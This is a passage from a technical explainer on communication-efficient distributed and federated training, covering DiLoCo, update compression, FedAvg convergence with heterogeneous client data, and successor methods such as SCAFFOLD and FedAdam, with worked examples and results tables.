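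In DiLoCo, each group, or worker, starts from the shared model and trains on its own portion of the text for several hundred steps. The workers then average their changes and treat the result as a gradient, as in FedOpt. Douillard and colleagues used eight workers and 500 local steps per round on a model with 150 million parameters that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. With 500 times less communication, DiLoCo scored 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from data-parallel training with the same data and computation. At 1,000 local steps, perplexity was 2.9% worse than at 50, with a twentieth of the communication.

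Plain FedAvg did not achieve this. When Douillard and colleagues applied the averaged change with SGD, as FedAvg does, the model performed poorly even after they tuned the learning rate. They succeeded with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total of past updates and continues partly in their direction. The workers also use AdamW instead of SGD. AdamW scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

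DiLoCo's setting leads to other differences from FedAvg. The workers belong to one organisation, or at least to one project, and there are usually fewer than a hundred. They take part in every round, so each can keep its optimiser's running statistics between rounds, which a phone that trains once cannot do. The basic algorithm gives every worker equal weight because all process the same amount of text. Workers don't need to keep their text private from each other, and engineers can usually shuffle it, so DiLoCo avoids much of the difficulty that non-IID clients cause for FedAvg.

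Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. They trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with 30 local steps. Compared with data-parallel training, the final loss was 0.18% and 0.19% lower, respectively, with two workers, and 0.18% and 0.29% higher with four. Total communication fell by a factor of more than 100. The 30 local steps explain a factor of 30, and the rest presumably comes from DiLoCo's tolerance of larger batches, which reduce the total number of steps.

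These comparisons make the local steps look slightly better than they are. DiLoCo with a single worker, which saves no communication, also beat data-parallel training by about 0.2%, so part of the advantage comes from the additional momentum step. Four workers had a loss about 0.5% higher than that single worker, which is a better estimate of how much training separately raises the loss. This increase is smaller for larger models. With eight workers, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data-parallel training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion.

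Adding workers or local steps still worsens results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the effect of local steps to workers drifting further apart before they average, which makes the average less like a data-parallel update. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the effect of additional workers to their optimisers, because each worker estimates gradient statistics from its own small share of the batch and uses them to rescale its steps before averaging. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the number of local steps during training, similar to what McMahan and colleagues had suggested for $E$.

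### Making the messages smaller

FedAvg reduces the number of messages but not their size. Every upload contains one number for each parameter, however many local steps the client took before it. Compression reduces the size of each message, so the two savings multiply.

An update can be compressed by using fewer bits per number. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, sent each number in four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. These bits give the direction of each change and its size to roughly the nearest power of two. The receiver adds up the updates in full precision, so rounding errors don't build up in the sum. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality, even for models with a billion parameters. If four bits were also enough for the digit network, its 1.3 GB of uploads would shrink to about 170 MB.

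Four bits seem to be near the limit for this simple approach. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) tested several precisions on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16 bits, four bits raised the validation loss by 0.09%, two bits by 32% and one bit by 83%.

The alternative is to send only some of the numbers. Douillard and Donchev's team tried this too, keeping either a random subset or the largest values, and it did significantly worse than lowering the precision. SparseLoCo, the method that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced, makes it work by remembering what it left out. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) gives the steps. In round $t$, worker $m$ has a change $\Delta_m$ to report and a store $e_m$ of earlier changes that it has not yet sent. It computes

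$$e_m \leftarrow \beta e_m + \Delta_m, \qquad \hat\Delta_m = Q\big(\text{Top-}\kappa(e_m)\big), \qquad e_m \leftarrow e_m - \hat\Delta_m .$$

$\text{Top-}\kappa$ keeps the $\kappa$ entries with the largest magnitudes and sets the others to zero. $Q$ rounds the kept entries to a few bits, and $\beta$ controls how quickly old leftovers fade. The worker sends $\hat\Delta_m$.

Suppose there are three parameters, $\beta = 1$, no rounding, and the worker can send only one number at a time. If the first change is $(0.50, 0.20, -0.10)$, the worker sends 0.50 and stores $(0, 0.20, -0.10)$. If the next change is $(0.10, 0.15, -0.05)$, adding it to the store gives $(0.10, 0.35, -0.15)$, and the worker sends 0.35 for the second parameter. Without the store, it would have sent only 0.15, and the earlier 0.20 would have been lost. A parameter that changes slowly but steadily is therefore still updated,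 though with a delay.

### Total traffic and the speed of the link

Sending less data overall reduces the required link speed by a smaller factor. Charles and colleagues simulated a model with 10 billion parameters and asked how fast the link between data centres must be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Data-parallel training needed 222 Gbit/s. With 100 local steps, total traffic fell a hundredfold, but the link still needed 23 Gbit/s because all the workers waited while the whole model crossed the network at once.

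Streaming DiLoCo spreads this burst out by dividing the model into pieces and synchronising them at different times. Workers go on training while a piece is in transit. Douillard and Donchev's team combined this with 100 local steps and four-bit numbers to train a model with a billion parameters on 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The two workers exchanged 1.10 TB, compared with 441 TB for data-parallel training, and the final loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67. The team estimated that training over a 1 Gbit/s link would take 0.88 hours instead of 109. The method needs 66% more memory for the model and the optimisers' records, but most of the extra data can be kept in ordinary memory outside the accelerator chips.

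Google's later system, Decoupled DiLoCo, does not require workers to keep in step. A central synchroniser, much like FedAvg's server, waits only for a minimum number of workers and a short grace period. Since workers may have processed different amounts of text, the system no longer weights them equally but gives more weight to those that processed more, as FedAvg does. In a simulation with eight data centres, one-second steps and 95% of the time spent computing, data-parallel training needed 198 Gbit/s of bandwidth, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with four-bit compression.

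The team also tested the system in a real training run, with a 12-billion-parameter model and eight workers spread across four regions of the United States. It ran about as fast as the same system inside one data centre, while data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives link speeds of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and a speed advantage of more than 20 times. But the technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

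SparseLoCo has been used in the conditions least like a data centre's. Its developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with 30 local steps per round and up to 20 participants who could join and leave. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model of the same size, also trained with SparseLoCo over ordinary internet connections, and finds it broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale. The SparseLoCo paper's comparison included Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Matching that model shows that training over slow links works at this size, but not that it keeps up with the best current models.

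## Does it converge when clients hold different data?

Phones and hospitals can't shuffle their data together as data centres can, so each client trains towards the model that best fits its own data. The average of those models generally doesn't have the lowest loss on all clients' data combined. A problem with two clients and one parameter is enough to show this.

### Two clients and one parameter

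Client A's loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. Client B's loss is $\tfrac12 \cdot 4(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 10$ and curves four times as sharply. The clients hold equal amounts of data, so the shared loss is the average of the two. Its slope is $\tfrac12[w + 4(w-10)]$, which is zero at $w = 8$. The shared optimum is closer to B's optimum because B's loss rises four times as much as A's for the same distance from the client's own optimum.

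Both clients start a round at $w$ and take $u$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, using exact gradients. Each step multiplies A's distance from 0 by $1-\eta$ and B's distance from 10 by $1-4\eta$. Over the whole round, each client covers a fraction of the distance to its own optimum:

$$c_A = 1-(1-\eta)^u, \qquad c_B = 1-(1-4\eta)^u .$$

A moves by $-c_A w$ and B moves by $c_B(10-w)$. The average stops changing when these two moves cancel, which gives the fixed point:

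$$c_A w = c_B(10-w) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{10\,c_B}{c_A+c_B}.$$

With one local step, $c_B$ is exactly four times $c_A$, so FedAvg settles at 8. With more local steps, B slows down as it nears its optimum while A is still moving, so the ratio $c_B/c_A$ falls and the fixed point shifts towards A's optimum.

| Learning rate | Local steps | A covers | B covers | FedAvg settles at | Shared loss there | Distance to that point left after each round |
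|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 8.00 | 20.00 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 99% | 6.04 | 24.80 | 18% |
| 0.1 | Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 31.25 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 34% | 7.78 | 20.06 | 78% |

Client drift causes the shift from 8 to 6.04. Even when a round starts at the shared optimum, the averaged model moves away from it. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, A goes from 8 to 2.79 and B goes from 8 to 9.99, so the average is 6.39. With unlimited steps, each client returns its own optimum, and the sharper curvature of B's loss no longer affects the average.

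Avoiding this slows convergence, as the last column shows. With ten local steps, a learning rate of 0.1 makes fast progress towards the wrong point, while 0.01 settles close to the right one. But ten steps at 0.01 converge no faster than a single step at 0.1 and use ten times the computation. A smaller learning rate reduces drift mainly by giving up the extra progress that the local steps were meant to provide.

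Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives the same result for any number of parameters when the losses are quadratic, as in squared-error regression. Let $A_k$ be the matrix of client $k$'s curvatures and $w_k^\star$ its optimum. If the clients have equal weight and the learning rate is small enough, FedAvg converges to

$$w_\infty = \Big(\sum_k C_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k C_k\, w_k^\star, \qquad C_k = I-(I-\eta A_k)^u .$$

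The server learning rate does not appear in this formula, so tuning it changes how fast FedAvg converges but not the point it converges to. Patel also shows that the error disappears in this setting if the clients have the same optimum, or if their losses have the same curvature, however far apart their optima are. If B's loss were $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, for example, A and B would each cover the same fraction of the distance to their own optimum, and FedAvg would settle at 5, which would then be the optimum of their average loss.

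Patel suggests that drift could help the model on new data, because local steps reduce the influence of clients with unusually sharp losses, which may come from overfitting or corrupted data. In the example, B's weight in the final answer falls from 80% to 50%. However, the evidence for a benefit is a simulation with one outlying client, and if B's data are sound, 6.04 is a worse answer to the stated problem.

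### A guarantee that needs a shrinking learning rate

Li and colleagues proved a convergence rate for FedAvg in 2019 without assuming IID data or that every client takes part. They made four assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The curvature of each client's loss never exceeds a constant $L$, so a sufficiently small step is always safe.
- **Strong convexity.** The curvature is at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction, so each loss is a single bowl with no flat floor. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition if the loss includes a penalty on large parameters. Neural networks do not.
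- **Bounded noise.** A gradient from a random example on client $k$ differs from that client's full gradient by at most $\sigma_k^2$ in mean square.
- **Bounded gradients.** The mean squared size of these random gradients never exceeds $G^2$ during training. B's gradient, $4(w-10)$, grows without limit as $w$ moves away, so this amounts to assuming in advance that the run stays in a limited region.

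Suppose that all clients take part, and let $T$ be the number of steps that each client takes over the whole run, so there are $T/u$ rounds. Write $\kappa = L/\mu$ and $\gamma = \max(8\kappa, u)$, and set the learning rate at step $t$ to $2/(\mu(\gamma+t))$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_T)] - f^\star \le \frac{\kappa}{\gamma+T-1}\left(\frac{2V}{\mu} + \frac{\mu\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w_1-w^\star\rVert^2\right),$$

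$$V = \sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 6L\Gamma + 8(u-1)^2G^2 .$$

The left side is the expected gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss. Only $T$ grows during training, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, written $O(1/T)$. The three parts of $V$ come from gradient noise, differences between clients, and local steps.

The heterogeneity term is $\Gamma = f^\star - \sum_k p_k F_k^\star$, where $F_k^\star$ is the lowest loss that client $k$ could reach with its own model. It measures how much sharing one model raises the clients' average loss. In the two-client example, each client could reach zero loss alone, but the shared optimum has a loss of 20, so $\Gamma = 20$. For IID clients with plenty of data, $\Gamma$ is close to zero.

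The bound is loose in some cases. When $u = 1$ and every client takes part, FedAvg is ordinary SGD on the shared loss, so differences between clients do not harm convergence, but the bound still includes the term $6L\Gamma$.

Li and colleagues used the bound to estimate how many rounds it takes to reach a given accuracy. One part of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of local steps $u$ and another shrinks like $1/u$, so some intermediate $u$ should need the fewest rounds. In their logistic regression tests, the number of rounds fell and then rose as $u$ increased on datasets where clients held different amounts of data. This did not happen on MNIST with equal-sized clients, and they did not explain why.

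They also proved that the learning rate has to shrink to guarantee that FedAvg reaches the optimum. They constructed a regression problem on which FedAvg with a fixed learning rate $\eta$, $u > 1$ local steps and exact gradients settles at a distance from the optimum that is at least proportional to $(u-1)\eta$. The two-client example behaves the same way. For small $\eta$, it settles about $2.4\,\eta(u-1)$ below 8. With ten local steps and $\eta = 0.01$, this formula gives a shortfall of 0.216, compared with a true value of 0.220.

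If the learning rate shrinks during training, the fixed point moves back towards 8 and the model follows it. But if the rate shrinks so quickly that the sum of all the learning rates is finite, the model can stall before it reaches 8. A rate that falls like $1/t$ avoids this, because its sum grows without limit. In the example, the schedule in the theorem starts at 0.0625 and is below 0.002 after 100 rounds of ten steps, and at that rate the fixed point is 7.96. The shrinking rate also slows progress late in training, which Li and colleagues concede may cancel some of the benefit of local steps.

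Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Linear Speedup Analysis of Stochastic FedAvg and Nesterov Accelerated FedAvg*, sharpened the result under the same assumptions. With all $K$ clients taking part, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{KT} + \frac{u^2}{T^2}.$$

Doubling the number of clients $K$ therefore halves the leading term. The number of local steps per round, $u$, can grow to about $\sqrt{T/K}$ before the other term becomes as large, where $T$ is the number of steps each client takes in total. With 100 clients and 10,000 steps each, that is about ten local steps per round, ignoring constants.

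The result is much weaker when only $m$ clients take part in each round, because the leading term becomes $u^2/(mT)$. With $R$ rounds, $T = uR$ and the term equals $u/(mR)$, so for a fixed number of rounds the bound gets worse with every extra local step. McMahan and colleagues saw the opposite in most of their experiments, evidently because their problems were easier than the worst case the bound covers.

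### Accuracy losses on one-class clients

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, measured how much an extreme split could harm the performance of neural networks. They divided each training set equally among ten clients, all of which took part in every round. In some runs each client had examples of only one class, and in others each had two. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings of ten spoken keywords. The baseline was SGD on shuffled data, with batches ten times as large because each FedAvg round combines the work of ten clients.

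On IID data FedAvg nearly matched SGD, with 82.6% against 84.1% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller batch size. The other splits cost this many percentage points of test accuracy:

| Data on each client | Client batch size | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 100 (50 for keywords) | 2.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| Two classes | 10 | 1.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| One class | 100 (50 for keywords) | 6.5 | 37.7 | 43.6 |
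| One class | 10 | 11.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 |

In the worst CIFAR-10 result, accuracy was about 33%, where guessing would give 10%. Smaller batches mean more local steps, and they increased the accuracy loss when each client held only one class. But at the larger batch size, making five passes over the data instead of one barely changed the loss (37.1 points with five passes, 37.7 with one), so it does not simply grow with the number of local steps.

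Zhao and colleagues also took a CIFAR-10 network already trained with SGD and continued training it with FedAvg on non-IID clients. Its accuracy dropped, as happens in the two-client example when a round starts at 8.

They then varied the split more gradually. For each client they added up the absolute differences between its class proportions and the overall ones, a quantity they call the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes it runs from 0 for a perfectly mixed client to 1.8 for a client with one class. CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over five splits at each distance, fell slowly at first and then very fast:

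| Distance | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.764 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 54.4% | 44.0% |

At a distance of 1.764, about 98% of each client's examples come from one class. The other 2% raised accuracy by ten points compared with clients that had only one class. Clients with 91% of their data in one class (a distance of 1.62) lost about 12 points. The well-known losses of 50 points or more therefore come from a very narrow range of possible splits.

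These results are from 2018 and use small networks, and Zhao and colleagues noted that even their SGD accuracies were below the best at the time. They also cut the learning rate on CIFAR-10 by 0.8% every round. The sum of such rates is finite, so some of the gap may be due to unfinished training.

### Local steps against large batches

A fairer test of local steps compares FedAvg with a method that uses the same amount of communication and computation, such as mini-batch SGD. In mini-batch SGD, each client still computes $u$ gradients per round, but computes all of them at the global model. The server averages them and takes one step, which can be large because the averaged gradient is accurate. Differences between clients cause no drift, because every step follows the gradient of the shared loss.

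Mini-batch SGD does much better in the two-client example, where one step on the averaged gradient with a learning rate of 0.4 reaches exactly 8 from any starting point. But the example favors it because there is only one curvature to handle. When a loss curves 1,000 times as sharply in one direction as in another, a learning rate that is safe in the steep direction makes little progress in the flat one. Plain gradient descent then needs many steps, and clients can take them locally without more communication.

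Researchers compare the methods through the error that each can guarantee after $R$ rounds. Let $D$ bound the distance from the starting point to the optimum and let $\sigma$ measure the gradient noise. For IID clients with convex quadratic losses, Patel gives the following guarantees, leaving out constants:

| Method | Error from distance still to cover | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with all $K$ clients | $LD^2/(uR)$ | $\sigma D/\sqrt{KuR}$ |
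| Mini-batch SGD | $LD^2/R$ | $\sigma D/\sqrt{KuR}$ |
| One client training alone | $LD^2/(uR)$ | $\sigma D/\sqrt{uR}$ |

FedAvg gets the better entry in both columns. With enough local steps, a single round would do.

This advantage does not extend to all smooth convex losses. Patel recounts that Woodworth and colleagues proved a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that includes FedAvg, again with IID clients. They constructed a problem on which no algorithm in the class, whatever its settings, can get below a certain error. The best possible guarantee comes from either mini-batch SGD or one client training alone, whichever is better on the problem, when both use acceleration (a form of momentum that speeds up gradient descent). FedAvg's guarantee can therefore beat that of mini-batch SGD only where a single client's already does. Patel finds this surprising, because FedAvg often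 beats both in practice, and suspects that identical clients are a poor model of real ones.

### When clients agree on the optimum

Real clients with different data might still share an optimum, for example if one large model fits everyone's data perfectly. Glasgow and colleagues proved a lower bound on FedAvg's error when clients differ. According to Patel, that bound goes to zero when clients share an optimum and take unlimited local steps, which left open whether one round of communication could be enough in that case.

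FedAvg can converge when clients hold different data, as Patel shows with a two-parameter problem. Client A's loss depends only on the first parameter and client B's only on the second, and both losses are lowest at $(10, 10)$. Starting from $(0, 0)$ and training to completion, A returns $(10, 0)$ and B returns $(0, 10)$, which average to $(5, 5)$. The next round gives $(7.5, 7.5)$, and each further round halves the remaining error, which more local training does not speed up.

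A server learning rate of 2 solves this problem in one round, so Patel constructs a harder problem on which FedAvg has an error of at least order $LD^2/R$ for any client and server learning rates. This matches the first term for mini-batch SGD and does not shrink with more local steps. Accelerated mini-batch SGD reduces the term to $LD^2/R^2$, and Patel proves that no algorithm in the class can improve on accelerated mini-batch SGD's guarantee under this assumption.

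### When local steps provably help

Woodworth and colleagues proved that FedAvg can beat mini-batch SGD with non-IID clients, assuming that any two clients' gradients differ by at most a fixed amount at every possible model. Patel shows that this assumption is restrictive, since for quadratic losses it requires all clients to have identical curvature. The gradients in the two-client example differ by $40 - 3w$, which is unbounded, so the result does not cover even that problem.

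Patel instead assumes that the curvatures of any two clients differ by at most $\tau$. Under this condition the lower bound for FedAvg includes the terms

$$\frac{\tau D^2}{R} + \frac{LD^2}{uR},$$

which leave room for a large gain over the $LD^2/R$ of mini-batch SGD when $\tau$ is much smaller than $L$. A lower bound only leaves room for a gain, but Patel also proves upper bounds that improve in the same way as $\tau$ shrinks, and concludes that similar curvature is both necessary and sufficient for local steps to have an advantage.

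FedAvg's advantage depends on which method it is compared with. Suppose $\tau$ is 1% of $L$ and each client takes 100 local steps. FedAvg's two terms then add up to 2% of $LD^2/R$, one-fiftieth of the term for plain mini-batch SGD. However, the term for accelerated mini-batch SGD is $LD^2/R^2$, which is smaller than FedAvg's total after about 50 rounds. These estimates ignore constants, but they suggest that FedAvg has its clearest advantage when only a few rounds are possible.

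In squared-error regression, curvature depends only on the inputs, so $\tau = 0$ for two clients with the same input distribution, even if their labels follow different rules. If their inputs differ, $\tau$ can be large even when they label in the same way. The standard non-IID splits give clients different classes of image, which changes the inputs as well as the labels, and so probably the curvature.

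The guarantees also improve when the curvature of the loss changes little from one model to another. A quadratic loss has constant curvature. Where curvature changes quickly, noise can push the clients' models off the optimum in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove that error even if the data are IID. Nobody has yet worked out exactly how the two effects combine. Patel expects differences between the clients' optima to matter even when $\tau = 0$, but the current lower bound for FedAvg does not include this effect.

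### Neural networks and partial participation

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so researchers prove something weaker. They show that the gradient of the shared loss becomes small, meaning that training reaches a nearly flat point. That point need not be a good model. Most of these proofs assume bounded gradient dissimilarity:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\lVert\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le \zeta^2+\psi^2\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \quad\text{for every } w .$$

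Under this condition, clients' gradients may differ only by a fixed amount plus a multiple of the shared gradient's size, even at models that training would never reach. Nobody can check that for a population of phones. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* constructs two smooth losses that break the condition. The losses oscillate in opposite directions, with swings that get steeper further from the origin. Their average is smooth and its slope never exceeds 1, but the clients' own slopes grow without limit, so no finite $\zeta$ and $\psi$ satisfy the condition.

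The same paper proves convergence without this condition. It measures the differences between clients by $\Gamma$, the quantity Li and colleagues used, with all clients weighted equally. $\Gamma$ is finite whenever each client's loss has a lower bound, as ordinary losses do because they cannot fall below zero. The proof also relaxes the noise assumption by letting the variance of client $k$'s gradients be as large as $a + b\,[F_k(w)-F_k^\star]$, so gradients can be noisier where the model fits badly. It still requires smooth losses, which strictly excludes networks whose activation functions have a sharp corner at zero.

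Let $\Delta$ be the initial gap between the shared loss and its minimum. If the server picks $m$ of the $K$ clients at random in each of $R$ rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient over the run is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta\,(a+b\Gamma+b\Delta)}{m\,u\,R}} \;+\; L\big(\Delta+\sqrt{\Delta\Gamma}\big)\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{mR}},$$

plus terms that shrink faster with $R$. The expression on the left comes from gradient noise and falls with more clients, more rounds or more local steps. The one on the right comes from hearing only some of the clients. It vanishes if all of them take part, and it doesn't depend on $u$, whereas in the closest earlier analysis it grew like $\sqrt{u}$. With millions of phones, $(K-m)/(K-1)$ is practically 1. Once the noise is small, extra local steps then no longer reduce the bound, and the server needs more clients per round or more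 rounds.

The theorem also requires a learning rate of $\eta \le 1/(8u(L+b))$, so doubling the number of local steps $u$ halves the largest allowed rate. In the two-client example, where $L = 4$ and there is no noise, the limit for ten steps is about 0.003, and the rate of 0.1 used with ten steps is 32 times that. The guarantee therefore covers only local training that stays close to a single gradient step, and it does not explain the large communication savings that McMahan and colleagues obtained from long local training.

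The paper's experiments use problems with one parameter. In one of them, 40 clients have losses of the same shape, with minima spread over increasingly wide ranges. As the range widened, $\Gamma$ rose from 4.8 to 52.7, and the final gap in the loss with four clients per round rose almost fivefold. The smallest $\zeta^2+\psi^2$ that satisfied the older condition stayed between 0.96 and 1.00, so it did not reflect the added difficulty.

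### Wider networks lose less

Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, tested whether a network's width affects how much accuracy it loses when clients hold different data. They divided MNIST or CIFAR-10 among ten clients using a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$, and each client took five SGD steps per round. The table shows the accuracy (in percent) that each network lost compared with IID data. Width is relative to the narrowest network of the same type.

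| Network and data | Width 1 | Width 2 | Intermediate width | Largest width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 17.4 | 9.5 | 6.3 (4×) | 2.0 (16×) |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 26.7 | 5.1 (8×) | 2.4 (32×) |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 44.6 | 29.1 | 18.7 (4×) | 14.8 (16×) |

The trend is the same in all three, but the widest residual network still lost 14.8%. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

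Jian and Liu explain the trend with a theory of very wide networks. As the width $n$ grows, each parameter has to move less to change the output, and the network behaves more like a linear function of its parameters. They prove that the average distance between the clients' models and the global model is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their bound on how far the global model moves from its starting point shrinks at the same rate, so the clients need not be any closer together relative to how far they have moved. The gain comes from the near-linearity, because if outputs are linear in the parameters, averaging the parameters also averages the outputs, and the average can't be much worse than the models that went into it.

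The proof assumes squared-error loss, full gradients and a learning rate proportional to $1/n$, and it treats training as a continuous process. For infinite width, Jian and Liu also prove that FedAvg gives the same model as training on the pooled data. This result ignores terms of second order in the product of the learning rate and the number of local steps. Those terms move the fixed point away from 8 in the two-client example, so the equality holds only where drift within a round is already negligible.

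The experiments used an ordinary learning rate and the usual classification loss, so they are better evidence of what happens in practice than the infinite-width theorem. However, wider networks require more communication, which the accuracy figures don't measure. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of their width, so a network 16 times as wide has up to 256 times as many weights to upload in every round.

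## Do newer training algorithms beat it?

Among the main successors to FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD change the local step, FedNova changes the average, and FedAdam changes what the server does with the average. The earlier problem with two clients and one parameter shows how each change affects client drift. Its shared optimum is 8, but FedAvg with ten local steps and a learning rate of 0.1 settles at 6.04.

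### What each successor changes

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, penalises a client for moving away from the global model. Client $k$ minimises $F_k(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$ instead of $F_k(w)$, so its local step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,[\nabla F_k(w)+\mu(w-w_t)].$$

The method needs no extra traffic and no memory between rounds, and it lets slow devices return unfinished work. In the two-client problem, the settling point moves from 6.04 with FedAvg to 6.42 with $\mu=1$ and 7.14 with $\mu=4$. But each round leaves 38% of the remaining distance to the settling point with $\mu=1$ and 65% with $\mu=4$, compared with 18% for FedAvg. A stronger penalty reduces drift mostly by making clients move less.

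Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *SCAFFOLD*, estimate the drift and subtract it. Each client stores a vector $c_k$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these vectors, $c$. The local step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,[\nabla F_k(w)-c_k+c].$$

If the estimates are good, the client's own pull cancels and the step follows the shared gradient. After training, the client replaces $c_k$ with either its gradient at $w_t$, which takes another pass over its data, or the average of the gradients it computed during the round, which doesn't. With the first option, starting from zero, the two-client model overshoots slightly and is at 8.03 after six rounds. SCAFFOLD therefore removes the drift without slowing training. It doubles the traffic, because the server sends $c$ and the clients return the change in $c_k$ along with the model, and every client must store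 a vector as large as the model between rounds.

FedNova addresses a different problem, which is that clients with more data take more local steps and so count too heavily in the average. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, divide each client's update by its number of steps $u_k$ before averaging, and then scale the result back up:

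$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\Big(\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\Delta_k}{u_k}.$$

In the earlier round, clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples changed a parameter by $+0.20$, $-0.10$ and $-0.50$. If they took 60, 30 and 10 steps, FedAvg moves the parameter from 1.00 to 1.04, while FedNova moves it to 0.82. The results differ because FedNova accounts for the number of steps, and the smallest client moved the parameter furthest per step. FedNova adds only one number per client to the communication. But when all clients take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so it also settles at 6.04 in the two-client problem.

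FedAdam leaves the clients alone. The server applies Adam, a standard optimiser, to the averaged update $\Delta_t$:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\Delta_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_s\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

For each parameter, $m_t$ is a running average of recent updates and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. If one parameter changes by 0.1 every round and another by 0.001, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ approaches 1 for both, and both move by about $\eta_s$ per round, as long as $\epsilon$ is small enough. Only the server needs extra memory to store these averages.

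*Client-Centric Federated Adaptive Optimization* (2025) credits this kind of server step with mitigating client drift. The step can't remove drift by itself, because the server stops only where the average update is zero, which is still 6.04 in the two-client problem. It can help indirectly by making smaller client learning rates practical. With a client rate of 0.01, the model settles at 7.78, but 78% of the distance to that point remains after each round. Raising the server rate from 1 to 4 cuts that to 14%, so the model converges faster than with the original FedAvg and settles much closer to 8. This requires only FedAvg with a tuned server rate, not Adam.

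| Method | Extra traffic | Extra memory between rounds | Two-client problem settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | None | 6.04 |
| FedProx, $\mu=1$ | None | None | 6.42 |
| SCAFFOLD | Twice as much in total | One model-sized vector per client | 8.00 |
| FedNova | One number per client | None | 6.04 |
| FedAdam | None | Two model-sized vectors on the server | 6.04, if it settles |

### Tests with many clients

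Reddi and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedAvg with server momentum, FedAdam and SCAFFOLD on seven tasks. With server momentum, the server steps along $m_t$ without dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$. They sampled ten clients per round, or 50 for next-word prediction, and each client made one pass over its data. Training ran for 1,500 to 4,000 rounds. They tuned each method's client and server learning rates by grid search, so their FedAvg is the stronger, tuned version. They picked the settings with the lowest training loss because a company training on phones often has no validation data.

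The table gives validation accuracy in percent, averaged over the last 100 rounds. For the tagging task, it gives the share of correct tags among the model's top five suggestions.

| Task | FedAvg | FedAvg with server momentum | FedAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 44.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Handwritten characters | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 56.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
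| Next word on Stack Overflow | 19.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Tags for Stack Overflow posts | 30.0 | 36.9 | 65.8 |

FedAvg is competitive on the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks but does clearly worse on the rest. Adding momentum closes most of the gap, except on the tagging task. That task uses a linear model with separate parameters for each word. A rare word appears on few phones, so the average updates to its parameters are tiny. Adam enlarges these updates. Douillard and colleagues found a related problem in DiLoCo, where plain averaging trained a language model poorly and server momentum fixed it.

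FedAdam was also easier to tune on next-word prediction. It did well over a broad range of client learning rates, while momentum worked with only a few for each server learning rate. The extra constant $\epsilon$ mattered little, and $10^{-3}$ was nearly as good as any other value on almost every task.

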